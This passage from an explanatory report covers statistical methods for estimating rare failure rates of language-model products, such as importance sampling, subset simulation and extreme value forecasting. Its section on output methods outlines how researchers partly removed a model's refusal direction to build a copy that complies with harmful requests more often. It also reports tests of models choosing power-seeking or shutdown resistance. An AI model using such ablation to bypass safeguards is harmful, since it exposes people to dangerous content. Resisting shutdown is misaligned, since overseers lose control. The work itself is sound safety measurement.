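Here ρ is the correlation between results on the same contract. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if all the questions about a contract succeed or fail together. With 20 questions per contract and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. A test of 2,995 questions on 150 contracts gives about as much information as 447 independent tests. If all the answers are correct, they support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 150 instead of one in 1,000.

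Asking more questions about the same contract soon adds little information. At this correlation, five questions about a contract are equivalent to 2.3 independent tests, 20 are equivalent to 3.0, and no number is equivalent to more than 3.3.

Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 results per prompt and measured a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 results carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. A much smaller correlation can matter when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models with neighbouring scores on MMLU-Pro, whose 14 subjects contain about 859 questions each. The median correlation within a subject was 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88, and it reached 31.5 for one pair of models.

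The contract service can't estimate the correlation between failures from a test with no failures, so it would have to use earlier tests in which some answers were wrong. Even then, the effective number of tests is only a rough guide. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals can fail on small evaluations and on those with clustered questions. The contracts may be clustered too, for example if one client supplied 50 copies of the same lease with different names and dates.

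### Mistakes by the grader

When real failures are rare, even a very accurate grader produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the service fails on one request in 10,000. Its grader recognises 95% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and accepts 99.9% of correct ones (its specificity). On a million answers, the expected results are:

| | Flagged as wrong | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong answers | 95 | 5 |
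| 999,900 correct answers | 1,000 | 998,900 |

About 91% of the flags are false, and the measured failure rate is 11 times the true one. A test that requires zero failures would be useless with this grader, because even a perfect system would get about 30 flags in 29,956 runs. Dobi and colleagues similarly warn from their own work that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false.

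There is a standard correction for this, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models that grade other models:

True rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

In the example, the measured rate is 0.1095% and the false-flag rate is 0.1%, so the formula gives 0.0095% / 94.9%, or 0.01%, which is correct. But the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the grader's false-flag rate were actually 0.09% and the service used 0.1%, the estimated failure rate would be slightly below zero. Measuring the false-flag rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 384,000 answers that people had already confirmed as correct, which is more than the number of tests needed for a limit of one in 100,000.

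It is better to have lawyers check only the flagged answers. For a limit of one in 100,000, they would check a few hundred answers, at a cost of about $10,000 instead of $9 million at the prices above. This plan misses the wrong answers that the grader accepts, so the service can divide the required number of tests by the grader's sensitivity to allow for them. At 95% sensitivity, the number rises only from 299,572 to about 315,000.

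The grader's sensitivity is therefore crucial, and it can be far lower than a developer hopes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that judged conversations with transaction agents in live use, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a grader caught a fifth of individual failures, the contract service would need about 1.5 million tests. Dividing by the sensitivity also assumes that the grader has some chance of noticing every kind of failure. If the grader always misreads a type of amendment that the service also misreads, more tests will never expose the error. *Catching One in Five* concludes that a report of no failures from a judge with low sensitivity can't put an upper limit on the true failure rate without separate human checks.

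### Updates to the model

Test results apply to the version tested. Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only its failure-free operation since the last change. For a language-model product, a change could be a new model, revised standing instructions, or different software for preparing the documents.

Frequent model updates limit how much evidence of reliability a service can collect from ordinary use. The contract service would need 109 days of traffic to collect 1.09 million requests. If its provider replaced the model every 90 days, each version would handle only 900,000 requests, which would support a claim of no better than one in 300,000 even if every answer was checked and correct. OpenAI's deployment study covered four models released within about seven months, so a 90-day cycle is not unusually short.

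The developers can keep the contracts and rerun them all on each new version of the service. Each rerun takes 18 hours and, at the prices above, costs $40,000, plus about $33,000 for lawyers to check about 1,100 false flags. But if the developers adjust the service whenever it fails on a stored contract, it may do better on those contracts than on new ones. They would then need a fresh sample for the final test.

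## Estimating failure rates too low to count

A tester who knows where failures are likely can measure a low failure rate with far fewer runs by testing those cases more often than they occur in real use, then scaling the results back down. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The contract service's test of 1,000 contracts from each length band was a simple version. Several studies from 2026 have applied importance sampling and related methods to language models.

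### How importance sampling works

Let P(x) be the probability that input x arrives in real use, and Q(x) the probability that the tester picks it. Let y_i be 1 if test i fails and 0 if it succeeds. With n inputs drawn from Q, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × (y_1 × P(x_1)/Q(x_1) + … + y_n × P(x_n)/Q(x_n))

If the tester picks an input 50 times as often as users send it, a failure on that input counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as every input that can fail has some chance of being picked under Q.

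Suppose that 1% of requests fall in a known failure region, where the service fails 5% of the time, and that it fails on one in 100,000 of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.001% = 0.051%. A tester with 10,000 tests could spread them in proportion to use or give half of them to the region:

| | In proportion to use | Half in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the region | 100 | 5,000 |
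| Tests elsewhere | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Expected failures in the region | 5 | 250 |
| Expected failures elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Weight of a failure in the region | 1 | 0.02 |
| Weight of a failure elsewhere | 1 | 1.98 |
| Standard error, as a share of the true rate | 44% | 11% |

Sampling in proportion to use would need about 175,000 tests to get the error down to 11%.

About two-thirds of the remaining variance comes from tests outside the region. In 95% of such experiments, none of these 5,000 tests fails. In most of the others, one test fails, and because its weight is 1.98, it raises the estimate by almost 40% of the true rate.

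### Failure regions nobody has found

If a second region, unknown to the tester, receives one request in 10,000 and the service always fails there, the true failure rate rises to 0.061%. But in 60% of experiments with the half-and-half split, none of the 5,000 tests outside the known region lands in the second. The estimate is then usually about 0.050%, with a calculated standard error of 0.003 percentage points, so the true rate is more than three standard errors above the estimate.

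Plain sampling would miss the second region in only 37% of experiments, because more of its tests fall outside the known region. Increasing the known region's share to 9,900 of the 10,000 tests shrinks the calculated error to 0.002 points but raises the chance of missing the second region to 99%.

If the failures in a region this small were severe, their rate would be about 36 times the contract service's limit of one severe failure in 365,000 requests. To have a 95% chance of hitting the region at least once, the tester needs about 30,000 tests drawn in proportion to use, the same number the zero-failure rule gives for a limit of one in 10,000. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed to measure a region that someone has already found, but not the number of ordinary tests needed to find a new one by chance.

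*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest behaviours, so its estimate of how often they occur is zero.

### Chance in the input and chance in the output

Whether a request fails can depend on which answer the model happens to generate, as with System A, or on the input, as with System B.

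Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety tests concentrate on the input and neglect the output. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1.0, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

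A method that works on the input estimates p, the failure probability per request for a stated distribution of inputs. A method that works on the output estimates f(x), the failure probability on one particular input x. To get p from f(x), a tester has to repeat the estimate for many inputs and average the results.

### Inputs: the cross-entropy method

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three models on nine templates for school word problems, with blanks for names and numbers. Each template had roughly 100,000 versions. In one template, the model has to work out how many blue golf balls a juggler has, given the total number of balls, the fraction that are golf balls, and the fraction of those that are blue. They took a majority vote over several answers to each version and counted a failure when the vote was wrong or tied.

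The failures clustered on particular values. For gpt-oss-20b, about 82% of the failures on the juggling problem occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions. The model would set up the calculation correctly, then write that 84 × 2/7 is 12 instead of 24. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 86% of the failures on a problem about sweetened drinks involved a ratio with one cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons needlessly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% of the failures on a harvest problem involved a field of area 35.

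Increasing the number of votes from 8 to 24 cut gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on the juggling problem from 0.14% to 0.03% and made the remaining failures more concentrated. On a scale where 0 means that failures are spread evenly over a blank's possible values, the most affected blank rose from 0.69 to almost 0.90. Voting removes random slips but leaves the inputs that the model gets wrong nearly every time, so its value as a defence is limited.

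To exploit this pattern, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which learns a good Q from the failures themselves:

1. Start with every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems from the current Q, run the model and keep the problems it fails.
3. Weight each failure by P/Q and calculate how often each value appears among the weighted failures.
4. Move Q a tenth of the way towards those frequencies, and repeat for ten rounds.
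5. Mix the final Q with the original distribution, so that no problem becomes impossible to draw.
6. Apply the importance-sampling formula to problems drawn from this mixture.

The fifth step limits the damage from a badly learned Q. If a tenth of the mixture is the original distribution, no failure can have a weight above 10.

The largest saving was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the harvest problem, where an equally precise estimate took 156 times fewer runs. That was with votes of 16. With votes of 8 on the same problem, the saving was 2.75-fold, and no other combination of model and template reached 20-fold. Most savings were more than twofold, but some were close to nothing, especially where failures were common or widely spread. Kim and colleagues also report results for the best of many batch sizes, and a tester wouldn't know in advance which size was best.

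Even a modest gain in efficiency can make a useful comparison practical. On a problem about fish, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate when each answer was decided by a vote over 16 samples. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed on 0.061% of versions of the problem and gpt-oss-20b on 0.025%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would not detect.

The method needs only prompts, answers and a way to grade them, so it can work on a model behind an API. Its main weakness is that it can learn only from failures that occur in its samples, so a batch with none leaves Q unchanged. The evaluation left out nine model-template pairs because the model had no failures in about 100,000 versions, but a rare-failure method would be most valuable in those cases. Q also treats each blank separately, so it can only roughly represent a failure that depends on two values together, such as 35 × 43.

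The contract service has no templates, but it could adapt the idea to its logs, where each contract has the same P. After grading a first sample, the service could oversample contracts with features that the failures share, such as several amendments, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

### Inputs: subset simulation

Subset simulation can start without any known failures because it approaches failure in stages. If one input in 10,000 fails, a failure is hard to find directly, but it may be easy to find the worst tenth of inputs, then the worst tenth of those, and so on. Multiplying these shares gives the probability of failure. Structural engineers have used the technique for more than two decades, according to *SCARCE* (2026).

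Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting shows the steps:

1. Choose a severity score and a target. Here the score is the number of tokens generated, and the target is 20,000.
2. Draw 1,000 random prompts and run them. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens, so that became the first threshold.
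3. Make small random changes to the 100 prompts behind those responses, and keep a change only if the new response still passes the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat with the new set. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens.
5. When the target comes within reach, count how many of the current prompts meet it. In the last set, 33.5% did.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. It took 3,700 runs. Ordinary sampling would be expected to produce only one such response in that many runs. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts. In nearly all those cases, it used the whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

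Eshra and colleagues made each artificial prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and using the vocabulary of a small second model to turn them into 40 tokens. Changing the second model changed the results by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron-Nano-9B produced over-long answers on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary but on only 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions and do not estimate how common over-long answers are in real use.

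The researchers checked the method against ordinary sampling in four cases, and the average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval each time. They don't claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events, which they couldn't check. The derivation also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. This was true of the ten open models they tested, but not of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they ran with the providers' default random sampling.

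The severity score is the main obstacle for document work. A notice period is either right or wrong, so it has no intermediate stages like those between an answer that is a little too long and one that is far too long. The contract service could score each contract by the share of ten answers that are wrong, using ten times as much computation, but every contract that the model reliably gets right would still score zero. *SCARCE* notes that designing a good score requires detailed knowledge of the failure region, and proposes a method for cases where experts can't supply it.

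### Outputs: an altered copy of the model

For a fixed input, the tester can't choose which answer the model gives, but can sample from a different model that fails more often. Angell and colleagues did this by weakening a model's tendency to refuse:

1. Compare the model's internal signals on harmful and harmless requests to find the direction in which they differ.
2. Partly remove that direction while the model runs. The result is an altered copy that complies with harmful requests more often.
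3. Keep the copy close to the original, either by blending the two models' token probabilities or by using the copy for only the first few tokens of each answer.
4. Choose the strength of the change and the blend with a version of the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests.
5. Sample answers from the copy and have a judge model mark the harmful ones. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

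Suppose the copy gives 200 harmful answers in 500 tries, and those harmful answers have an average weight of 1/2,000. The estimated probability for the original model is then 200/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 5,000. At that rate, sampling the original model directly would have a 90% chance of finding no harmful answer in 500 tries.

The estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, each tested on 20 innocuous questions. However, 10,000 samples can't confirm a probability far below one in 10,000, so the smallest estimates remain unchecked. The judge's mistakes also carry over into all the estimates.

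Angell and colleagues then had another model reword the harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate f(x) for one wording can therefore be far from the risk when other people ask for the same thing in different words.

The method requires the model's weights, so customers who use a model through an API can't apply it. It also requires examples of the behaviour. Refusal has a well-studied internal direction, but nobody in these studies looked for one that corresponds to overlooking an amendment.

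In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for examples by training the altered copy. They adjust the model's parameters to make the target event likelier, and limit the adjustment when the importance weights become unstable. On two small models, they estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. In the test whose results were easiest to check, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events between one in 10 million and one in a billion, even counting training. Individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters), 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value.

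Both approaches can miss whole kinds of failure. If the altered copy rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces, most batches will contain no example of it and their estimates will be too low. When an example does appear, its weight can be so large that it dominates the estimate.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead take every token from the original model. They start many answers to the same prompt, pause them at intervals and group them by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then keep more copies of the answers that seem likely to fail and fewer of the common ones. A partial answer that carries 1% of the total probability might become five copies with 0.2% each. Because the weights always add up correctly, poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The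 best signals for grouping come from inside the model, so this method also needs access to it.

### Outputs: amplifying a failure that training suppressed

Developers often train a model further to make a known failure rarer, then struggle to measure how rare it has become. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use the training itself to guide their estimate of the failure rate. Their main example is a version of Qwen3-8B that they trained to write code that compares passwords safely. The model fails when it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the password. A sample of 2,000 answers usually contains no such failure.

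The first step is to amplify the failure. Let M be the model before the extra training and N the model after it. For each possible next token, the amplified model has

log p_α = log p_M + α × (log p_M − log p_N) − constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives N at α = −1 and M at α = 0. Raising α above 0 moves the result further from N, the safer model. If M is ten times as likely as N to write an unsafe token, each increase of 1 in α multiplies that token's probability by ten before rescaling.

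The second step is to choose the strongest amplification at which the failure rate still seems to grow by a steady factor per step. Too little amplification produces no failures, and too much makes nearly every answer fail, so the rate stops rising. The researchers find the right level from how far the token probabilities have moved, which requires sampling answers but not grading them.

Finally, they grade about 1,000 answers at that level and extrapolate back:

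rate at β = rate at α* × e^((β − α*) × s)

Here α* is the chosen level, β is the level of the model of interest, and s is the slope of the log failure rate. The slope comes from the same batch and is the average, over the failing answers, of how quickly each answer's probability changes with amplification.

In the password example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α* = 4.5, a rate of 12.1%. The trained model is 5.5 steps back. If the slope were 1.5, its failure rate would be 12.1% × e^(−8.25), or about one in 32,000. If the slope were 1.65, the rate would be about one in 72,000. A 10% error in the slope changes the result by a factor of more than two, and the error could be larger if the line assumed to be straight is curved.

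The estimates were nevertheless good. Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 of them with direct counts, some of which had taken more than 100,000 answers, and 37 were within a factor of three. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. The comparison included only cases where the direct count had found at least five failures, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are at rates too low to check.

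The researchers also applied importance sampling to the same batches. On short expressions, where a failure can take only one form, both importance sampling and extrapolation worked well. On whole functions, the amplified model sometimes failed in different ways from the real one. For one task, none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared among the amplified failures, and importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low, while extrapolation was 31% too high. On another task, in every failure counted, the trained model loaded a file the safe way, as it was trained to, but mishandled an error. Extrapolation also had trouble there, and one of its estimates was about eight times too low. Importance sampling was usually more accurate when the amplified failures covered the real ones.

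The method requires the full token probabilities of both versions, which developers have for their own models and anyone can obtain for open ones. It also works only for a failure that the extra training changed. The contract service could use it to check whether training on amended contracts had worked, but it wouldn't help with a failure that nobody had tried to fix.

### What long contexts would add

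All four main studies used short prompts:

| Study | Chance covered | Access needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Input | Prompts and answers | Word problems of a few sentences |
| Eshra and colleagues | Input | Prompts and answers | Artificial prompts of 40 tokens |
| Angell and colleagues | Output | Model weights | Single questions to models without reasoning |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Output | Token probabilities of two versions | Short coding prompts, with answers of at most 160 tokens |

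Nobody has shown that their savings carry over to documents of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and there are reasons to expect smaller ones.

Cost is one obstacle to using Kim and colleagues' procedure on very long contracts. The smallest version uses ten batches of 500 problems, so it would need 5,000 contracts. At the prices assumed earlier, a request about a very long contract costs $1 to run, and a lawyer's check costs $240. Running each contract 16 times for a vote would cost $80,000 in total, and lawyers would charge $1.2 million to work out the correct answers. Word problems avoid the legal fees because a formula gives the answer.

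Methods that work on the output need less of the lawyers' time, because 500 answers to one question can all be compared with the same correct answer. Testing one contract would cost $500 for the model and $240 for the lawyer, but would give f(x) for that contract only. Testing 1,000 contracts would cost $740,000, although a provider that processed each contract once and reused the result for all 500 answers would pay much less.

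The space of inputs is also far larger. Kim and colleagues could run every version of their templates and see which blank mattered, but a contract has no fixed list of blanks, and the feature that triggers a failure may be one nobody has thought to record. In the pseudo-word experiment, hardly anything about a question predicted whether irrelevant text would make a model fail on it. Searching shortened documents to save compute could also miss failures that occur in long ones, since short and long filler disturbed largely different questions in gpt-5.4. Subset simulation is also difficult because it needs small random changes that turn one realistic contract into another while preserving the mix found in real use.

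Long outputs make importance weights unstable. The weight of an answer is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the original model and the altered copy accumulate. If every ratio were 1.01, the weight would be about 5 after 160 tokens. After 2,400 tokens, roughly the output of a coding agent over eight steps, it would be more than 20 billion. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but their product still varies more as the answer gets longer. Researchers who use the same weights to train models have had this problem. *VESPO* (2026) finds that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with output length, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the weights can span several orders of magnitude on long agent sessions.

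This instability comes from long outputs, not from long inputs by themselves, because both models receive the same document and only the tokens they generate enter the product. A 200-token answer about a 900-page agreement is therefore manageable, but a long chain of reasoning may not be, even about a one-page lease. Angell and colleagues' option of using the altered copy for only the first few tokens also helps, since every later ratio is exactly 1. But some long-context failures arise late in the answer, as when irrelevant text leads a model to skip the checks that normally follow its first result. Altering only the opening may do little to make those failures more frequent.

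## Forecasting the worst failures at deployment scale

If users send a million requests, the riskiest will usually be riskier than any in a developer's test of a thousand. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, offers a way to estimate how much riskier. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, using tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk in deployments of up to 500,000.

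### The statistics of maxima

The average of many independent measurements tends towards a bell curve, almost regardless of what they measure. Extreme value theory has a similar result for the largest measurement, which under fairly general conditions follows one of three types of distribution. The Weibull type has a hard upper limit. In the Gumbel type, large values become rarer exponentially, and in the Fréchet type they become rarer much more slowly. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) traces this result to work by Fréchet in 1927, which Fisher and Tippett, Gnedenko and later de Haan developed into a full solution.

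Griffin and Burns write in *Realism in Statistical Analysis of Worst Case Execution Times* that the Gumbel distribution was first used to model floods. It makes extrapolation simple, because each tenfold increase in rarity adds about the same amount to the measurement. If the once-in-10-years flood is four metres high and the once-in-100-years flood is five, the once-in-1,000-years flood should be about six. Software engineers have used the distribution since 2000 to estimate the longest a program might take to run, which matters when a car's steering system has to respond by a deadline.

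### Extending a line from ten points

A test with no failures gives a thousand identical results, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate f(x), the failure probability on each request x, which can be above zero even where a few tries produce no failure. The method has five steps:

1. Draw m test requests from the same distribution as real use, and estimate f(x) for each.
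2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log f(x)), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Out of 1,000 requests, the highest represents the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest the top 1 in 100.
4. Fit a straight line, score = a + b × log n, where the top 1 in n requests reach that score.
5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment and convert the score back to a probability.

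The score rises with the probability but has no upper limit. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 50% has a score of 0.4, and 99% has a score of 4.6.

Suppose the contract service estimates the probability of a severe misreading for 1,000 contracts. The top 1 in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10^−4. A line through these two points gives:

| Rarity of the contract | Score | Probability of a severe misreading |
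|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| Top 1 in a million | −1.00 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Each tenfold step adds 0.41 to the score, which shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4 to −2.67 to −1.78.

Small measurement errors grow as the line is extended. If the true probability for the top 1 in 1,000 were three times lower or higher than measured, the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 would be 0.3% or 6.1%. A line through ten points depends less on any one of them, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which requests happen to be in the test.

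They expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with model training. A language model's prediction error falls along a predictable curve as developers train it with more computing power. Trying more requests and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so its result might follow a similar curve. The argument is plausible, but extreme value theory also allows the other two types of tail. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) cites research on program running times in which all three types occurred and assuming only one could give unsafe estimates.

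### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities, which can differ greatly for the same system. The last column applies the line above to 100,000 contracts:

| Measure | Meaning | Contract service |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest f(x) among the n requests | 1.7% |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of requests whose f(x) exceeds a chosen threshold | 1 in 2.6 million, for a threshold of 10% |
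| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure when each request gets one answer | 12% |

Aggregate risk extends the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, to requests with different failure probabilities:

1 − (1 − f(x_1)) × (1 − f(x_2)) × … × (1 − f(x_n))

In the example, the average probability of a severe misreading is about one in 750,000, which is within the service's limit of one in 365,000. Over a million contracts, the chance of at least one severe misreading is still nearly three-quarters. At larger volumes, this aggregate risk approaches 100% and stops being informative, so the expected number of failures, about 13 for ten million contracts, is more useful. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the expected number of failures to compare models.

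Worst-query risk matters most when someone can send the same request repeatedly. A person who finds a request with a 1.7% chance of a harmful answer needs about 60 tries on average to get one.

The method helps little with the contract service's ordinary errors. The service fails on 3% of very long contracts, and if it fails nearly every time on some of them, a small test will already contain requests with f(x) close to 1, so there is no higher probability left to forecast. The method suits behaviours that are improbable on every request in the test, such as the severe misreadings in the example.

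### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests concerned harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 requests meant to elicit the information. The researchers then calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would answer with one particular harmful sentence. Each calculation takes a single run of the model, because the probability of a fixed sentence is the product of its token probabilities.

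They compared the Gumbel line with a log-normal fit, which uses all the test requests instead of the ten riskiest. It assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, so ordinary requests largely determine the forecast for extreme ones. For deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 requests, the results for worst-query risk were:

| | Gumbel line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
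| Forecasts below the true value | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. In many of these cases the forecast and the true probability were both tiny, since the average absolute error was always below two percentage points.

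The Gumbel line tends to overestimate the risk, because its forecasts are too low less often than those of an unbiased method, which would be too low about half the time. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it could delay a release unnecessarily. For a deployment of 10,000 requests, increasing the number of test requests from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.2 powers of ten to 1.3.

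The gap between the methods was wider for behaviour frequency, where the Gumbel line was off by an average of 0.8 orders of magnitude and the log-normal fit by 3.7. Slightly underestimating the riskiest probabilities can lead to a huge underestimate of how many requests pass a threshold. For aggregate risk, with 1,000 test requests, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel line and 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

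In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere in each answer. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 powers of ten when assuming that the deployment would be no worse than the test. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the deployment, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

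The method also worked for requests that did not try to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. But when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

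The hard part for document work is estimating f(x). A model can word a misreading of a contract in many ways, so f(x) can't be estimated from the probability of one fixed sentence. Seeing about ten failures on a contract with a failure probability of 10^−4 takes 100,000 answers, which would cost $3,700 for an average contract at the prices assumed earlier. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping requests early if they seem unlikely to be among the riskiest, and using importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later developed for this purpose.

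### Predicting unseen requests without a line

With their estimates of f(x), Angell and colleagues calculated the chance that the riskiest of n new requests exceeds a threshold. If F is the share of requests at or below the threshold, then

P(at least one of n requests exceeds the threshold) = 1 − F^n

Suppose two of 2,000 test requests each have more than a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer. F, the fraction of requests at or below 10%, is then 0.999, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests exceeds 10% is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

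The researchers tested this on 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They put 30% of the 7,725 versions in a test set and used it to predict the risk in the other 70%. The predictions were reliable at the thresholds they tried.

This was easier than forecasting a large deployment. The second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and because the split was random, almost every request had rewordings in both. Angell and colleagues describe the calculation as an application of extreme value theory, but they take F directly from the test data and don't rely on the three limiting distributions. Their method therefore assumes nothing about the shape of the tail, but it can't predict values above the highest one in the test. If no test request exceeds 50%, F is 1 and the predicted chance is zero for any number of new requests.

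### What has to hold for the line to work

The forecast requires test requests that come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues varied the number of requests but not the kind. They note that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. A change in the distribution of requests can therefore invalidate a forecast even if the line fitted the test data perfectly.

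The test must also contain enough extreme cases. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily small samples mislead, using tails fitted to toxicity scores for text from four open models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, the 100 highest scores suggested that adding noise to one model's input made its tail much heavier. The shape parameter, which is 0 for an exponential tail and larger for heavier ones, rose from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

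Zhou found two more false results in the same data. In the first, the tails looked heavy although they were close to exponential, because toxicity scores can't exceed 1 and bunched up below that limit. Converting the scores to an unbounded scale fixed this, and Jones and colleagues' score should help in the same way. The second was a difference between two models that appeared when the tail was defined as the top 3% of scores, but at none of the four other cut-offs.

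Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in the shape parameter takes at least 1,570 tail values per model. Jones and colleagues use ten because they fix the shape in advance and estimate only a line. Ten values may be enough to fit the line, but they give little evidence of whether the true tail bends away from it further out.

Forecasts become less certain as the deployment grows relative to the test. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, and expect that forecasting for billions of requests would need "only slightly more extrapolation" on their logarithmic plot. Jiménez Gil, Bate and colleagues (2017), in *Open Challenges for Probabilistic Measurement-Based Worst-Case Execution Time*, warn that estimates of a program's running time become more uncertain the further they are from the observed times. Their warning seems the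 better guide here, because a larger deployment is also more likely to include kinds of input that the test lacked.

### Failure regions the test has missed

Suppose one contract in 50,000 is a scanned document of more than 600,000 tokens, and the service severely misreads 90% of these documents because its software drops pages. A test of 1,000 contracts has a 98% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary contracts and may lie on a straight line.

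That line predicts a worst-query risk of 1.7% for 100,000 contracts. But there is an 86% chance that at least one of them is a large scan, which would make the true risk at least 90%. The true average probability of a severe misreading is about one in 52,000, which is seven times the service's limit, but the forecast of one in 750,000 puts the service comfortably within it.

Running times pose the same problem. A program may take a much slower route through its code for some inputs than for others. Griffin and Burns point out that if the slowest route is missing from the test data, a statistical fit can't take it into account. Extreme value theory also assumes that all the measurements come from one distribution, but running times from different routes come from several. The forecasts Griffin and Burns cite were much less accurate for a sorting program, whose work depends on its input, than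 for a simpler experiment in which the variation was close to random.

### Checks that can warn of a bad forecast

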